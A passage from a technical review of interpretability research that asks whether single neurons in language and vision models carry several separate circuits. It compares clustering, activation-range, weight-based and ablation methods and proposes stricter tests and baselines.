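The examples give some support to this suspicion. Bağcı and colleagues list machine-written descriptions and short excerpts for 18 subunits of three Gemma units. For at least seven subunits, all the excerpts shown share a word or string: "whiteness", "Middle East", "font", "wail", "Copyright", "public class" or the line that opens a Unix script. Other subunits are harder to explain this way. The excerpts for a subunit described as sports statistics mention points, completed passes and free throws, but share no distinctive word. Another subunit responds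 to cell biology in varied wording.

A language model described unit 543, one of the three original units, as responding to "mathematical limits and infinity", and this description scored 0.93 in a test of whether it predicts when the unit is active. But the unit also activates strongly on a passage about a chicken-and-waffle restaurant and one about a man on the federal no-fly list. A high automatic score for one description evidently doesn't rule out other behaviours.

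Bağcı and colleagues used four automatic tests to compare DUNE with other methods:

- *AutoInterp*: a language model describes a unit from examples, and the test measures how well the description predicts whether the unit is active on new ones.
- *Intruder*: a language model sees four passages that activate the unit and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out.
- *Embedding*: a separate text encoder has to distinguish activating passages from others.
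- *Simulation*: a language model uses the description to predict how strongly the unit activates at each point of a new passage.

The table gives some of the results for layer 16 of Gemma. Bağcı and colleagues tested published transcoders at three levels of sparsity, and the table includes the one with the highest intruder score.

| Units | AutoInterp | Intruder | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
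| Original outputs | 62.1 | 20.3 | 66.9 | 1.5 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 80.7 | 27.8 | 83.0 | 7.0 |
| Transcoder | 80.7 | 32.3 | 84.7 | 4.7 |
| DUNE | 75.9 | 20.8 | 69.5 | 8.3 |

The intruder test uses five passages, so guessing would score 20, and both the original outputs and DUNE's subunits are close to that. DUNE's score rises to 38.3 if "activating" means at least 75% of a unit's maximum, against 42.6 for the BatchTopK autoencoder. At a threshold of 25%, its AutoInterp score of 85.5 is the highest of any method. So the subunits' strongest responses have something in common that their weak responses lack, which is what one would expect if the split separates clusters among the strongest responses but does little to separate the weaker ones.

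DUNE's lead in the simulation test didn't extend to layer 13 of Gemma, where it scored 8.1 and the BatchTopK autoencoder scored 10.1, or to Qwen, where it scored 4.9 and the Matching Pursuit autoencoder scored 7.1. The language experiments also had no random split for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement over the original outputs comes from the clusters.

### Clusters of texts and descriptions

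Most studies of polysemantic neurons in language models do not examine upstream units. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, Kopf and colleagues' PRISM method. PRISM collects the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, clusters them, and has a language model summarise each cluster.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o to write broad explanations of what activates a neuron and split them into sentences that each state one condition. Another model embeds the sentences, the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups them, and the sentence closest to each group's centre becomes its label. GPT-4o then rewrites each label up to five times to improve its score, the correlation between the neuron's actual activations and those a simulator predicts from the label.

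Liu and colleagues studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models. Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama 3.1 8B, 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 2.3 to 2.4 in Qwen3 4B. Rewriting the labels raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.1 in every layer.

The better scores are evidence that the labels predict activations more accurately. The number of meanings is much harder to trust. By default, HDBSCAN cannot return exactly one cluster, so if Liu and colleagues kept the default settings, the smallest nonzero count it could return was two. The averages for Gemma and Qwen are barely above two. The most frequently active neurons may also respond to a wider range of texts than typical neurons do.

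Their own examples show how the count can go wrong. Neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama responds to the names of American towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. *NeuronScope* lists three meanings for it:

- the token "Rolla"
- towns known for an institution or event
- the names of populated places anywhere in the world

These are one idea stated at three levels of generality, so the procedure counted overlapping conditions separately. For neuron 8893 in the same layer, it also lost a condition that was clearly different. One of that neuron's three initial explanations concerns calculation and words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but calculation appears in none of the six final meanings, several of which are about symbols and comments in computer code.

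A neuron can respond to several meanings through a single pathway, so even a perfect count of its meanings wouldn't tell us how many pathways it has. For example, an earlier neuron might respond to both sports scores and measurements, perhaps because both contain numbers. A later neuron that gets its signal from this one would then activate on both kinds of text through the same pathway, although people and language models would label them as distinct.

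Conversely, two sets of upstream units can support a single meaning in one neuron. Suppose the college-town neuron responds to "Rolla" from the word alone but responds to "Auburn", which is also a hair colour, only when the word "university" is nearby. Clustering texts or descriptions would put both towns in one group, and only a profile of contributions could separate them.

### Concepts in different activation ranges

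Haider and colleagues suggest that a neuron may keep concepts apart by how strongly it activates. They studied several models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, on labelled texts, such as news articles about business, sport, science or world events. Their "neurons", like DUNE's, are coordinates of the hidden state. For each label, a neuron's activations roughly followed a bell curve. In the neurons most active for a label, the curves for different labels often had different centres.

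To test the idea, they tried to make a model fail on one label without affecting the others. For each neuron and label, they computed the mean activation μ and standard deviation σ, and set the neuron to zero only when its activation was within 2.5σ of μ. They compared this with setting the same neurons to zero on every input. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the target label and on the others. DBPedia is a set of encyclopedia entries on 14 topics.

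| Model and texts | Target, always zero | Others, always zero | Target, zero in range | Others, zero in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | −27.1 | +1.2 | −26.1 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

In GPT-2, the ranges protect accuracy on the other labels fairly well. In Llama, the other labels still lose roughly half to two thirds of their accuracy, so the ranges can't be very selective there. Such poor selectivity is likely unless the labels' mean activations are far apart. If two labels' activations follow bell curves of equal width, their means must be 2.5 standard deviations apart before one label's range excludes even half of the other's activations. When the means are one standard deviation apart, the range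 excludes only about 7%.

Part of the advantage should appear even with arbitrary ranges. Zeroing a neuron only some of the time changes the model less than always zeroing it, so it is likely to do less damage to the other labels. A fairer comparison would zero the same number of activations in randomly chosen ranges.

Activation ranges don't reveal pathways either. The toy neuron from earlier had an activation of 1 for both A and B, so its ranges would overlap completely even though A and B reached it through separate pathways. A single pathway can also produce both weak and strong activations if its input varies in strength.

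The news texts look more like a continuum than separate groups. For neuron 1525 in Llama, texts near the centre of the science and technology range were about microprocessors. Those near the top mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and those near the bottom mixed it with sport and world affairs. Haider and colleagues take this as evidence that each concept has a characteristic region. But mixed texts would also fall between the categories if the neuron tracked a single property that business news tends to have more of and sports news less.

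### Dividing a neuron by its weights alone

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that divides a neuron without running the model on any text. It works on actual neurons in the gated layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The method analyses the neuron's gate weights on the input side and, on the output side, the weights with which the neuron writes to the residual stream.

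ROTATE uses the model's vocabulary as a reference. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector w by the matrix U that the model uses to predict the next token gives a list z = wU, with one number per token. For many neurons, this list is a diffuse mixture of tokens. ROTATE searches for vectors close to w whose lists are concentrated on a few tokens.

It measures concentration by *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the entries after rescaling them to mean 0 and variance 1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 1% of the entries are +1 or −1 in equal numbers and the rest are 0, the kurtosis is 100. Neurons that other researchers had linked to a single concept provide evidence for this choice of measure. In Llama 2 7B, the median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than about 90% of random neurons in the same layers, and in OLMo 7B, about 95%.

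ROTATE then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a random vector h and reflect w in the plane at right angles to it, which gives a new vector v of the same length.
2. Adjust h to minimise −λ log(1 + kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cos(w, v). The first term rewards concentration, the cosine keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance between them.
3. Save v as a *vocabulary channel*.
4. Hide the tokens that stand out in this channel, so that the next search has to find others.
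5. Repeat until there are 50 channels.

Together the channels reconstruct the direction of w with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether a channel describes what activates the neuron. They had a language model describe the channel, then write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. For comparison, they ran the same test on random directions and on the sparse-autoencoder features that best matched the neuron's weights. The table shows the share of each that passed, for 100 random neurons in each layer.

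| Method | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Autoencoder features | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

The random baseline is high for a test at the 5% level, so a pass is weaker evidence than it seems, but ROTATE is well above that baseline in every layer. When Avrahamy and colleagues picked out the top tokens of wU in batches on Gemma, the method did no better than chance.

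Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from a neuron's weights and found that this selectively disabled the matching responses. Some of this selectivity follows from the algebra. Removing a channel v of length 1 from the weights w lowers the weighted sum for an input x by (w · v)(x · v). Inputs that align most with v therefore lose most, and they assign inputs to channels by this same alignment. The size of the effect is informative, but removing any v that points partly along w would produce an effect in the same direction.

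These channels are candidates for separate pathways, and they have the advantage of not depending on which texts a researcher collected. But they aren't evidence that a neuron has several pathways. ROTATE runs 50 searches for every weight vector, and step 4 ensures that their leading tokens differ, so even a neuron with one purpose would get 50 channels. The method also groups tokens by the directions they share, regardless of whether the model ever receives those tokens in separate contexts. The toy neuron's four equal weights didn't show which inputs arrive together, and a real neuron's weights may be just as uninformative about some groupings.

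When a neuron activates, it writes its whole output vector, so it promotes all the concepts in that vector at once. Two output channels would therefore count as two uses only if other parts of the network respond to one channel in some contexts and to the other in different contexts.

One could compare ROTATE with clustering by grouping a neuron's strongly activating texts twice, once by the input channel with the largest x · v and once by clustering their attribution profiles over upstream neurons. If the two groupings agreed, each would support the other, because they use different information. Agreement would be weaker evidence if both methods only sorted the texts by their activating word, so the test should include texts in which the same word appears in different contexts.

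### Neurons that matter for several tasks

A neuron can also belong to several circuits in the sense that it is important for several tasks. This is common if the criterion for importance is loose. Haider and colleagues took the 30% of hidden-state coordinates in GPT-2 that were most active for each label and measured the overlap between labels. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by over 60%, compared with the 30% expected for random sets of that size.

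They call a coordinate polysemantic if it is in the top 30% for more than one label. But some coordinates may be large on almost any text, and these would be in the top 30% for every label without representing any of them. Positive and negative reviews also share nearly everything except their verdict, including subject, vocabulary and style. A neuron whose only function is to detect film reviews would therefore be in the top 30% for both labels.

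The masking results have the same weakness as evidence for reuse. In Llama, zeroing the coordinates most active for one news label also ruined performance on the others. This could mean that the labels share neurons, but it could equally mean that the model no longer works properly after losing 30% of its hidden state. Zeroing a random 30% would have been a useful comparison. In BERT, by contrast, zeroing half of the coordinates left performance on the other labels intact, so a large overlap in activity doesn't always mean that the tasks depend on the same units.

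Overlap between small circuits is more informative. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 neurons. Two random sets of 200 would share 0.09 neurons on average, so even a handful of shared neurons would far exceed chance. Overlap is less informative when the shared neurons are active on almost everything, like the twelve that Arora and colleagues excluded.

A neuron that appears in small circuits for two unrelated tasks is strictly part of two circuits, but it may play the same role in both. For example, a neuron that detects plural nouns could help with grammar in one task and with counting in the other. Testing whether the neuron does two things would require comparing its upstream and downstream profiles across the tasks. If both profiles were similar, the tasks would share a component with one function. If both differed, the neuron would be a good candidate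 for the case described at the start, with separate input pathways and separate uses.

### Are neurons the wrong unit?

Many researchers doubt that single neurons are worth studying in language models. If features lie along directions that don't match the neurons, a neuron is a mixture with no meaning of its own, and it would be better to trace circuits through the features of a sparse autoencoder. DUNE's results for Gemma seem to support this view, since the original units have the lowest scores in the table on all four tests.

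However, those units are layer outputs, as are the coordinates that Haider and colleagues studied. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora and colleagues, compares circuits made of layer outputs with circuits made of neurons, taken after the nonlinear function. The neuron circuits had about 200 neurons, which made them smaller than the layer-output circuits and as sparse as circuits built from autoencoder features. This is strong evidence that neurons are useful for tracing circuits, and it suggests that some of the doubt about neurons comes from studies of layer outputs.

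The neurons in a small circuit for one task could do different jobs in other tasks, so finding such a circuit isn't evidence that each of its neurons has one meaning. A circuit for one task involves a narrow range of inputs, so a neuron that responds to both grammar and chemistry will show only its response to grammar on a set of grammatical sentences. This is a reason to study attribution profiles, which could reveal which of a neuron's pathways a particular task uses.

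Sparse autoencoder features aren't guaranteed to represent a single concept either. In the intruder test, a language model picked the odd passage out 28% of the time for the BatchTopK autoencoder and 32% for the best transcoder. Guessing would score 20%. Part of the failure may be due to the judging model or to weak activations, since the autoencoder's score rose to 43% at the highest activation threshold.

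Haider and colleagues also applied their ranges to autoencoder features. Zeroing a feature only within a concept's range harmed the target concept about as much as always zeroing it, but harmed other concepts less. They see this as a way to handle features that aren't completely monosemantic. The earlier objection applies here too. A more limited intervention would usually do less harm to other concepts, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of mixed features.

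Foote measured the mixing more directly, though only in an autoencoder for a toy network that recognises handwritten digits. He computed profiles for the images that activate each feature. For the median feature, the largest distance between any two profiles was 0.45, below his cut-off of 0.5, so the typical feature would form a single cluster. When he added a training penalty for features whose profiles vary, the largest distance fell to 0.28, but the reconstruction got worse. Substituting the autoencoder's output for the real activations then lowered the network's accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 1.5.

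The penalty also made features broader: the median feature activated on 32 test images, up from 7. Foote speculates that these features detect the same information in a wider variety of images. If so, a feature can respond to more varied images and still have a more uniform set of inputs, which is another reason not to judge the number of pathways by the variety of examples.

Foote also connects neurons that have several related clusters with *feature splitting*, in which one feature of a small autoencoder turns into several narrower ones when researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same model. The number of meanings a feature seems to have therefore depends partly on the size of the autoencoder. Neurons have the advantage that the model fixes their number. The same test for shared pathways can be applied to neurons and autoencoder features, because a feature also computes a weighted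 sum of its inputs and has an attribution profile on every sample.

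## Which interventions show that two clusters are two circuits?

An attribution profile describes what happened when the network processed an input, but a claim about circuits also covers what would have happened if some of the units had been silent. To test such a claim, researchers change the network, usually by *ablation*, which means replacing a unit's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input.

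Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call the *double dissociation* neuroscience's gold standard for establishing separate functions. In a double dissociation, damage to one brain region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. If a neuron's two clusters of samples, A and B, are two circuits, ablating the upstream units of cluster A should abolish the neuron's response to new A samples and spare its response to B. Ablating the upstream units of cluster B should do the opposite.

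The toy neuron h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1) has this pattern:

| Units set to zero | Response to A | Response to B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 1 | 0 |

One row alone would be weak evidence, because the two responses may differ only in strength. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(s − 1) from a single signal s, which is 2 on A inputs and 4 on B inputs. Halving s silences the neuron on A but leaves a third of its response to B, which could be mistaken for evidence that A has a partly separate pathway. Weakening s could never produce the opposite result, in which B is silenced and A is spared.

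### How much of the result is arithmetic?

The profile already shows the effect of setting units one layer back to zero, because removing a group of them lowers the pre-activation by exactly the sum of their entries. Ablating the units that contribute most to cluster A must therefore sharply reduce the response to that cluster's samples. Hesse and colleagues' subunits had to respond more to their own class for the same reason.

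To make the test informative, the researcher can choose the two groups of units on one set of samples and ablate them on another. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement, using 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons in a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. The new samples also need labels that don't come from their profiles, such as the dataset's own "lipstick" and "wild boar". Assigning each new sample to the nearest cluster centre would make the test circular again, because the samples assigned to A would be those whose profiles have large entries for A's units.

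Ablating units several layers back is also more informative, because attribution over a long path only estimates the effect of removing a unit.

Even with new samples, a continuum can produce something close to a double dissociation. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that x₁ and x₂ equal 1 − t, and x₃ and x₄ equal t. Ablating x₁ and x₂ leaves a response of ReLU(2t − 1). If one class of photographs lies at t = 0.2 and another at t = 0.8, the neuron loses its whole response to the first class and keeps 60% of its response to the second. Ablating x₃ and x₄ instead reverses these results. Averaged by class, the responses would suggest two pathways that overlap slightly.

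Plotting individual samples helps tell the two cases apart. Each sample is a dot. Its horizontal position is the share of the neuron's response that remains without A's units, and its vertical position is the share that remains without B's. If the two pathways are separate, the dots fall near (0, 1) and (1, 0). If they form a continuum, the dots run from (0, 1) down to (0, 0) and then across to (1, 0), because samples in the middle need both groups of units. The researcher has to include these intermediate samples, or the plot will have a gap that only reflects the choice of photographs.

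### An input that both pathways need

Two pathways can pass the test and still have something in common. Consider a neuron with a fifth input,

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 2x₅ − 3),

where x₅ is on for both kinds of input. The profiles are (1, 1, 0, 0, 2) for A and (0, 0, 1, 1, 2) for B. They still differ, with a cosine similarity of 4/6, or about 0.67.

| Units set to zero | Response to A | Response to B |
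|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 1 | 0 |
| x₅ | 0 | 0 |

The double dissociation is as clean as before, but ablating x₅ silences both responses, so the pathways are only partly separate. A researcher who ablated only the units that differ between the clusters would miss this.

Keeping one group of inputs and removing all the others would reveal whether that group depends on them. In the original toy neuron, x₁ and x₂ produce the full response to A on their own. In the version with a fifth input, x₁ and x₂ alone give a pre-activation of 2 − 3 = −1, so the response disappears until the researcher restores x₅. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* used both kinds of test on clusters of units, first silencing each cluster and then leaving only one cluster active.

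Whether x₅ is a shared part of the computation depends on the inputs the network receives. If x₅ is 1 on all of them, it acts as part of the bias, and 2 − 3 gives the original neuron's bias of −1. If x₅ is sometimes off, perhaps because it detects daylight, the neuron responds to "A or B, in daylight", and both pathways depend on x₅.

### Zero, average or resampled values

The replacement value used in an ablation can change the result. The next table shows the original toy neuron after ablating x₁ and x₂, on a dataset with equal numbers of A and B inputs.

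| Replacement for x₁ and x₂ | Response to A | Response to B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| Their average, ½ each | 0 | 2 |
| Values from a random input | 0.5 on average | 2 on average |
| Values from a B input | 0 | 1 |

Setting A's units to their average values abolishes the response to A but doubles the response to B, because it partly activates A's pathway where it would normally be silent. A researcher who counted any change as damage would wrongly conclude that the response to B depends on A's units.

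Zero works well here because x₁ and x₂ are zero on B inputs. For a unit that is never silent, zero may be far outside its normal range. Arora and colleagues give this as a drawback of zero ablation, and their main tests used averages. But an average can be just as unusual for a unit that is always either fully on or fully off. Using averages also hides any dependence on a constant input. If x₅ is always 1, its average is also 1, so replacing it changes nothing.

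Replacement values taken from real inputs are realistic individually, though perhaps not in combination. When testing two clusters, it is sensible to replace the values of A's units with values from B samples, whichever kind of sample is under test, and the values of B's units with values from A samples. This removes what is specific to a pathway and leaves shared inputs roughly unchanged. Zero ablation can then serve as a second test for shared inputs.

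Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found an example of this sensitivity. In one task, a model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. They replaced activations with those from a similar sentence in which the first year was 1901, so that almost any ending was valid. For this task and one other, replacing every activation in the model did less damage than replacing only those in the supposed circuit. This didn't happen with zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge how good the circuit is.

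### Baselines and effect sizes

Ablating any large group of upstream units will probably weaken a neuron, so ablations of the two clusters' groups need a baseline. One option is to split the same units at random into two groups, each matched to a real group in its total contribution to the neuron. Matching only the number of units would be unfair, since one group might supply most of the pre-activation and the other very little.

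Only one of the three ways to divide the toy neuron's four inputs into two pairs produces a double dissociation. If the researcher ablates x₁ and x₃, for example, A and B each lose one of their two active inputs, and both responses fall to 0. With twenty upstream units, there are 92,378 ways to form two groups of ten, so a double dissociation is very unlikely to arise by chance.

Outperforming random groups is easy in a large network, so the researcher should also compare the clusters with groups taken from another neuron's clusters, as in the harder test suggested earlier for DUNE.

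Shi and colleagues found that the choice of baseline changed the result for one of four circuits that other researchers had discovered in language models. They compared the damage from removing each circuit with the damage from removing random circuits of the same size. Removing any of the four did significantly more damage when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but this held for only three when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, including the proposed circuit.

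Units that respond selectively to one type of task may not be selectively important for it. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) ranked a language model's units by how strongly they activated for each type of task. Removing the top 1% for mathematical tasks harmed performance on social reasoning more than removing the top 1% for social reasoning. Even removing the lowest-ranked units affected performance. Finding these effects required testing the units selected for one task on the other, and removing low-ranked units as well as high-ranked ones.

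"Spared" also needs a definition. With few samples, a real drop in the response to B may not be statistically significant, so a nonsignificant difference doesn't establish that B is unaffected. The researcher should decide in advance how large a change still counts as sparing, perhaps 10%, and check that the uncertainty interval for the change lies within that margin. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in two of their tests, which a circuit passes if the test detects no difference. They didn't measure how often those tests miss a real difference.

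*B07 — Polysemanticity*, a page from a project on the validity of interpretability research, proposes a single measure of selectivity:

specificity = 1 − |change on task 2| / |change on task 1|.

It treats a specificity above 0.8 as a sign that a component serves only the first task. Setting the toy neuron's x₁ and x₂ to zero gives a specificity of 1. But an ablation that lowered the response to A by 1% and to B by 0.1% would still score 0.9, even though it barely changed either response, so it is safer to report both changes.

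A single striking neuron is also weak evidence about the layer it came from. A researcher could select neurons at random, before looking at their top images, and report the changes for all of them. The selection should include neurons that appear to have one cluster. K-means can still split these neurons' samples into two groups, and any dissociation between the groups indicates how large an effect the procedure creates by itself.

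### Does the output have different uses?

An upstream double dissociation shows that two signals can reach a neuron separately, but not that the neuron's output serves two purposes. To test that, the researcher has to ablate the neuron itself and compare the downstream changes on A with those on B.

The toy neuron passes this test in its original network, where its output h feeds two downstream units, P and Q. P also needs a context signal u that is on only for A inputs, and Q needs another that is on only for B inputs, so ablating h turns off P on A inputs and Q on B inputs.

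The same neuron could instead be an "A or B" detector, like the dog-head neuron, that feeds one downstream unit, R = ReLU(h), which stands for "dog". Ablating x₁ and x₂ removes the response to left-facing heads but not to right-facing ones, and ablating x₃ and x₄ does the reverse, so the upstream test gives the same perfect result as before. But ablating h lowers R from 1 to 0 whichever way the dog faces. The neuron fails the downstream test because its two input pathways serve the same use.

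In a real network, a researcher can ablate the neuron on each new sample and record the change in every downstream unit as a vector. After rescaling the vectors to length 1, the researcher can compare how similar they are within cluster A, within cluster B and between the two. If the vectors differ as much within A as between A and B, there is no evidence of separate uses.

A difference between the lists can also come from the background. Suppose left-facing dogs usually appear on grass and right-facing dogs on snow, and the next layer has separate units for "dog on grass" and "dog on snow". Ablating the dog-head neuron would then affect different units for the two directions, even though the neuron contributes "dog" to both. Repeating the ablation on photographs of dogs facing each way on each background would show that the affected units depend on the background rather than the direction.

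The toy network has a version of this problem that no experiment can completely remove. P receives only the number h and the context signal u, so if a researcher switched on x₃ and x₄ while u was on, h and P would both be 1, exactly as with x₁ and x₂. The A pathway belongs with P only because u is on whenever x₁ and x₂ are. That link holds for every input the toy network receives, whereas the link between a dog's direction and the background breaks when the dog turns round. The claim that a neuron has two uses is therefore stronger when the link holds across more varied samples.

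Some neurons can hardly pass the downstream test because of their position. Those that Dreyer and colleagues examined, including the lipstick-and-boar neuron, feed ResNet-50's final layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum. Ablating one of these neurons therefore changes the class scores by amounts that keep the same proportions to one another on every image. The effects could still differ once scores are converted to probabilities, since a small increase matters more for a class that is already near the top. But the clearest candidates for separate uses should be in earlier layers, where other units and further nonlinear functions can change the effect of a neuron's output.

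To connect the upstream and downstream halves, the researcher also ablates A's upstream units while holding the neuron at its original activation. In the toy network, P then stays at 1, so x₁ and x₂ affect it only through h. If P fell anyway, some of their influence would bypass h, and the drop in P would not be good evidence about this neuron.

### Precedents in networks that learn many tasks

Neuroscientists have run similar experiments on recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back as input at the next time step. They grouped a network's units by task rather than grouping one neuron's samples by attribution profile, but the reasoning behind the lesions is the same.

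Saha and colleagues studied networks that follow a 2019 design by Yang and others. The 2019 team trained one network of 256 units on 20 tasks like those that researchers give to monkeys. They measured how much each unit's activation varied within each task, used k-means to sort the units into about 15 clusters, and silenced one cluster at a time. One cluster was specialised for tasks that require responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus.

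The most relevant result comes from two tasks in which the network receives two signals and has to use one and ignore the other. Most of the units fell into three groups. Silencing the first group made the network fail when the first signal mattered but left the other tasks intact. Silencing the second group did the same for the second signal, and silencing the third impaired every decision task. The trained network therefore had the same structure as the neuron with x₅, with two separable parts that both depend on a shared one.

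The number of clusters depended heavily on the networks' nonlinear function. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or its smooth version, softplus, had over five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or rectified tanh, which level off for strong inputs, had two, the fewest the procedure allowed.

Saha and colleagues returned to the tanh networks with a more flexible test. They chose two tasks with nothing obvious in common, responding away from a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They looked for two parts of the network, one for each task, that could be ablated to impair that task and spare the other. Their index of double dissociation rises when an ablation impairs the intended task and falls when it impairs the other.

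| How they divided the network | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By units, using each unit's variation within the tasks | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By directions, after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By directions, after a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better assignment of units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The tasks therefore relied on partly separate directions in activation space that didn't align with individual units. Similarly, an upstream test of a neuron can miss two pathways if it looks for separable groups of units, because each pathway may be spread across the same units in different proportions.

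The scores aren't upper limits, because the search didn't maximise the index. If it had, the last row could never be lower than the one above it, since every rotation is also a linear map. Saha and colleagues trained each part to contain enough information for its own task, then used ablation on held-out data as a separate test. This makes the dissociation more convincing than if the search had aimed for it directly.

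*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* reports that silencing one cluster harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In two of those tasks, the lesion disrupted the network's activity during the response but not during the stimulus. An effect limited to the moment when a computation takes place is better evidence of a specific function than a drop in the final score.

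In 2022, another group of neuroscientists tested whether networks need clusters. They described each unit of a trained network by its connections and fitted either one Gaussian or a mixture of several to these descriptions. They then built new networks from units drawn at random from the fitted distribution. Networks drawn from one Gaussian could still perform some tasks, so any clusters in the original network had been unnecessary for those tasks. They could not perform a task in which context determines which signal counts, or one that required comparing two stimuli. Networks drawn from a mixture of two or more Gaussians could perform both.

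In one task, the same project found units that were highly selective for context but had no selective function, since silencing them did about as much harm as silencing random units. In the task where context mattered, the clusters did have separate roles. Clusters of attribution profiles could mislead in the same way, because they can be clearly separated even if the rest of the network doesn't use that separation.

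### When an intervention creates its own effect

Dividing a network by directions, as Saha and colleagues did, carries a risk that ablating whole units largely avoids. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this risk for *activation patching*, which replaces an activation on one input with its value on another. For example, patching an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" may change a model's answer from Rome to Paris. A researcher can also patch only the part of the activation that lies along one direction.

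Suppose a layer has two coordinates. Later layers ignore the first and use the second. The layer's activation is (1, 0) on input A and (−1, 0) on input B, so it has no influence on the difference between the model's answers. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections onto v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, and the new activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 · v = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it has on neither input, and the output changes. The patch has activated a dormant pathway by using a difference that has no downstream effect of its own. Ablating along v has the same flaw, because removing that direction turns (1, 0) into (½, −½), which also changes the output.

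Patching the two coordinates separately reveals the illusion. Patching only the first has no effect because later layers don't use it, and patching only the second has no effect because it is 0 on both inputs. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model, in a layer that earlier researchers had judged almost irrelevant to the task. They don't reject the technique, since they also found a direction that did carry the same information and confirmed its role with further experiments.

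The dispute that followed was partly about what an explanation is for. Wu and others replied in 2024 that directions found this way still let researchers predict and control a model's behaviour, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). That is a good defence if the aim is to steer the model, but a poor one for the claim that two circuits run through a neuron, because that claim is about how the network works when nobody intervenes.

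Ablation can also miss a real dependence. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that later components, normally inactive, can compensate when a researcher ablates an earlier one. A neuron's response may therefore persist after ablation even though it normally depends on the ablated units. This can't happen if the researcher changes only units in the layer directly below the neuron, but it can if the ablated units are further back. Holding the other units at their original activations would prevent the compensation.

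### More than one group of units can pass

A double dissociation doesn't identify the exact members of each pathway. In the toy neuron, setting either x₁ or x₂ alone to zero silences the response to A, so the group chosen for A can be x₁, x₂, or both. Three groups also work for B, and all nine combinations give a perfect double dissociation. If each group must also produce its response without the other units, only x₁ with x₂ for A and x₃ with x₄ for B remain.

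More than one answer can meet that requirement. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of these had about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.

The median number of interpretations of this kind grew from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

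These are toy tasks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to language models, though they think anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why. They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. For a neuron with two clusters, that depends partly on the claim. Many overlapping versions of the A pathway are harmless if none of them affects B. It would be a serious problem if one pair of groups separated lipsticks from boars and an equally good pair separated bright images from dark ones.

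Published circuits for language models are often larger than necessary too. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the circuit for comparing years, and about a fifth from another well-known circuit, without making either a worse match for the model. They add that such circuits aren't robust to changes in the experimental setup. A researcher can check this for a neuron by choosing the two groups of units again from new samples and seeing whether the same units return.

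### From a picture to two circuits

The claims below are in order of how much they say about the network, with the evidence that each one needs.

1. "The picture shows clusters." The islands should survive changes of settings and starting positions, and plots of null data should not contain similar ones.
2. "The profiles form clusters." The full profiles need a gap between the groups, and the same clustering procedure should find less separation in matched null data.
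3. "The clusters depend on this neuron." They should be clearer than clusters made with permuted weights or with the weights of other neurons that respond to the same samples.
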